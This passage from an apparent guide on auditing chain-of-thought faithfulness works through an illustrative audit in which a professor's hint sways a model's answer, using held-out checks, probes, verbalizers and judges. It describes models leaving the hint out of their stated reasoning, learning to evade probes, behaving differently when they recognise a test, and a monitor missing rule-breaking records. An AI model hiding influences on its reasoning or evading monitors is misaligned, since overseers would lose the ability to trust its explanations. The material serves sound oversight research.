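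A check can also influence training indirectly. Suppose developers save 20 versions of a model and keep the one that scores best on a faithfulness check. If all 20 are equally faithful and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the winner will score about 5.6 points above the average by chance. Repeated selection can also favour versions whose unfaithful reasoning the check fails to detect. Developers should therefore reserve at least one check for the final evaluation and replace it once its results have affected a decision about training.

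The reserved check also has to differ substantially from the others. A new probe trained on the same labels as the old one is a poor choice because a model that has learned to evade the old probe may also evade the new one.

### An audit of the Saturn question

An auditor wants to know whether the professor's opinion led the model to answer Saturn, and whether the argument about flattening played any part. The auditor has the model's weights, a probe and a verbalizer. Each chain of thought is about 500 tokens long, and the numbers in this example are illustrative.

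The auditor first saves 100 hinted runs with their activations, and writes down what each possible explanation predicts. Six changed questions are ready in advance:

- The professor favours Mars.
- The professor favours Jupiter.
- A student gives the opinion instead of a professor.
- The question says that Jupiter is flatter than Saturn.
- The question says that flattening also depends on a planet's density.
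- Saturn becomes option D, while the professor still favours B.

The auditor saves the runs before drawing two of them at random, in this case the first and the fourth. The other four remain unused for a later audit.

| Step | Tokens generated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Save 100 hinted runs | 50,000 | 60 answer Saturn |
| Have two judges read those 60 chains and answers | Very few | The strict judge finds 3 acknowledgments, the looser one 9 |
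| Ask 100 times without the professor | 50,000 | 15 answer Saturn |
| Ask 100 times with the professor favouring Mars | 50,000 | 55 answer Mars |
| Ask 100 times with Jupiter flatter than Saturn | 50,000 | 35 answer Saturn |
| Run 100 rollouts with the flattening sentence and 100 without it | Up to 100,000 | 75 answer Saturn with it, 55 without |
| Apply the probe to the 60 Saturn chains | None | It flags 30 |
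| Generate descriptions at 10 tokens in each of 20 chains | 100,000 | An authority appears in 8 of 10 Saturn chains and 7 of 10 Jupiter chains |

The whole audit generates up to 400,000 tokens, not counting the resources used to train the probe and the verbalizer. The most informative checks, which also need the fewest resources, come first. Asking again without the professor requires no labels or access to activations, and the resulting drop of 45 points is about 7.4 standard errors. An auditor who only wants to know whether the stated reasons are complete can stop there, after 100,000 tokens.

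The argument seems to have contributed to the answer, but the model also left out the professor's influence. In the later steps, making Jupiter the flatter planet lowers the number of Saturn answers from 60 to 35, although the professor still favours Saturn. Removing the sentence about flattening lowers the number from 75 to 55 in the chain tested. To save money, the auditor resampled at only one sentence.

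The judges should come from different developers, and at least one additional judge should see the answers without the reasoning. Exame reports a security simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as the monitor, missed 19% of the records where GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. When the monitor also saw the full chain of thought, it missed 51%. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the difference, but persuasive text may have made the monitor less accurate.

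### When the checks disagree

When the checks disagree, the auditor should consider what could explain it and choose a test that would distinguish the explanations. Taking a majority vote would be a mistake, because checks that share a component would get several votes for one piece of evidence.

In the audit above, the two judges disagree about what counts as an acknowledgment, so the auditor reports both numbers. Most reasoning chains never mention the professor, yet removing the professor changes the model's answers. This change in behaviour is better evidence than the text of whether the professor had an influence.

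The probe does not flag half of the Saturn runs, which conflicts with the behavioural result. The professor accounts for about 45 of the 60 Saturn answers, so before using the probe the auditor should put the chance that the professor caused any one of them at 75%. Suppose the probe flags 60% of the influenced runs and 20% of the others. The chance of influence is then 90% for a flagged run and 60% for an unflagged one. A missing flag is therefore weak evidence against influence, and the run is still more likely than not to have been influenced. A second probe trained on the same labels might add nothing.

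The verbalizer's result is also weak, because an authority appears almost as often in runs that ended in Jupiter.

In another audit, removing the professor might leave the answers unchanged while the verbalizer's descriptions mention a test. Either the professor never mattered, or the model recognised the test and answered differently than it normally would. The auditor can repeat the comparison with the same question in a realistic conversation, such as a student asking for homework help. If the answers still do not differ, it becomes more likely that the professor never mattered.

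A model might also pass every check its developers used in training but fail one they held in reserve. The auditor should give more weight to the reserved check, because the model may have learned to pass the others. A second reserved check can show whether the failure was a false alarm.

Some disagreements will remain after the budget runs out, so the auditor should decide in advance how to handle them. Knight and Leveson describe a railway control system in the Gothenburg area of Sweden that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red whenever their results differed. Similarly, an auditor who can't resolve a disagreement would stop relying on the chain of thought for the disputed question. Without accusing the model of deception, the auditor would not accept the lack of any mention of the professor as evidence that the professor had no influence.
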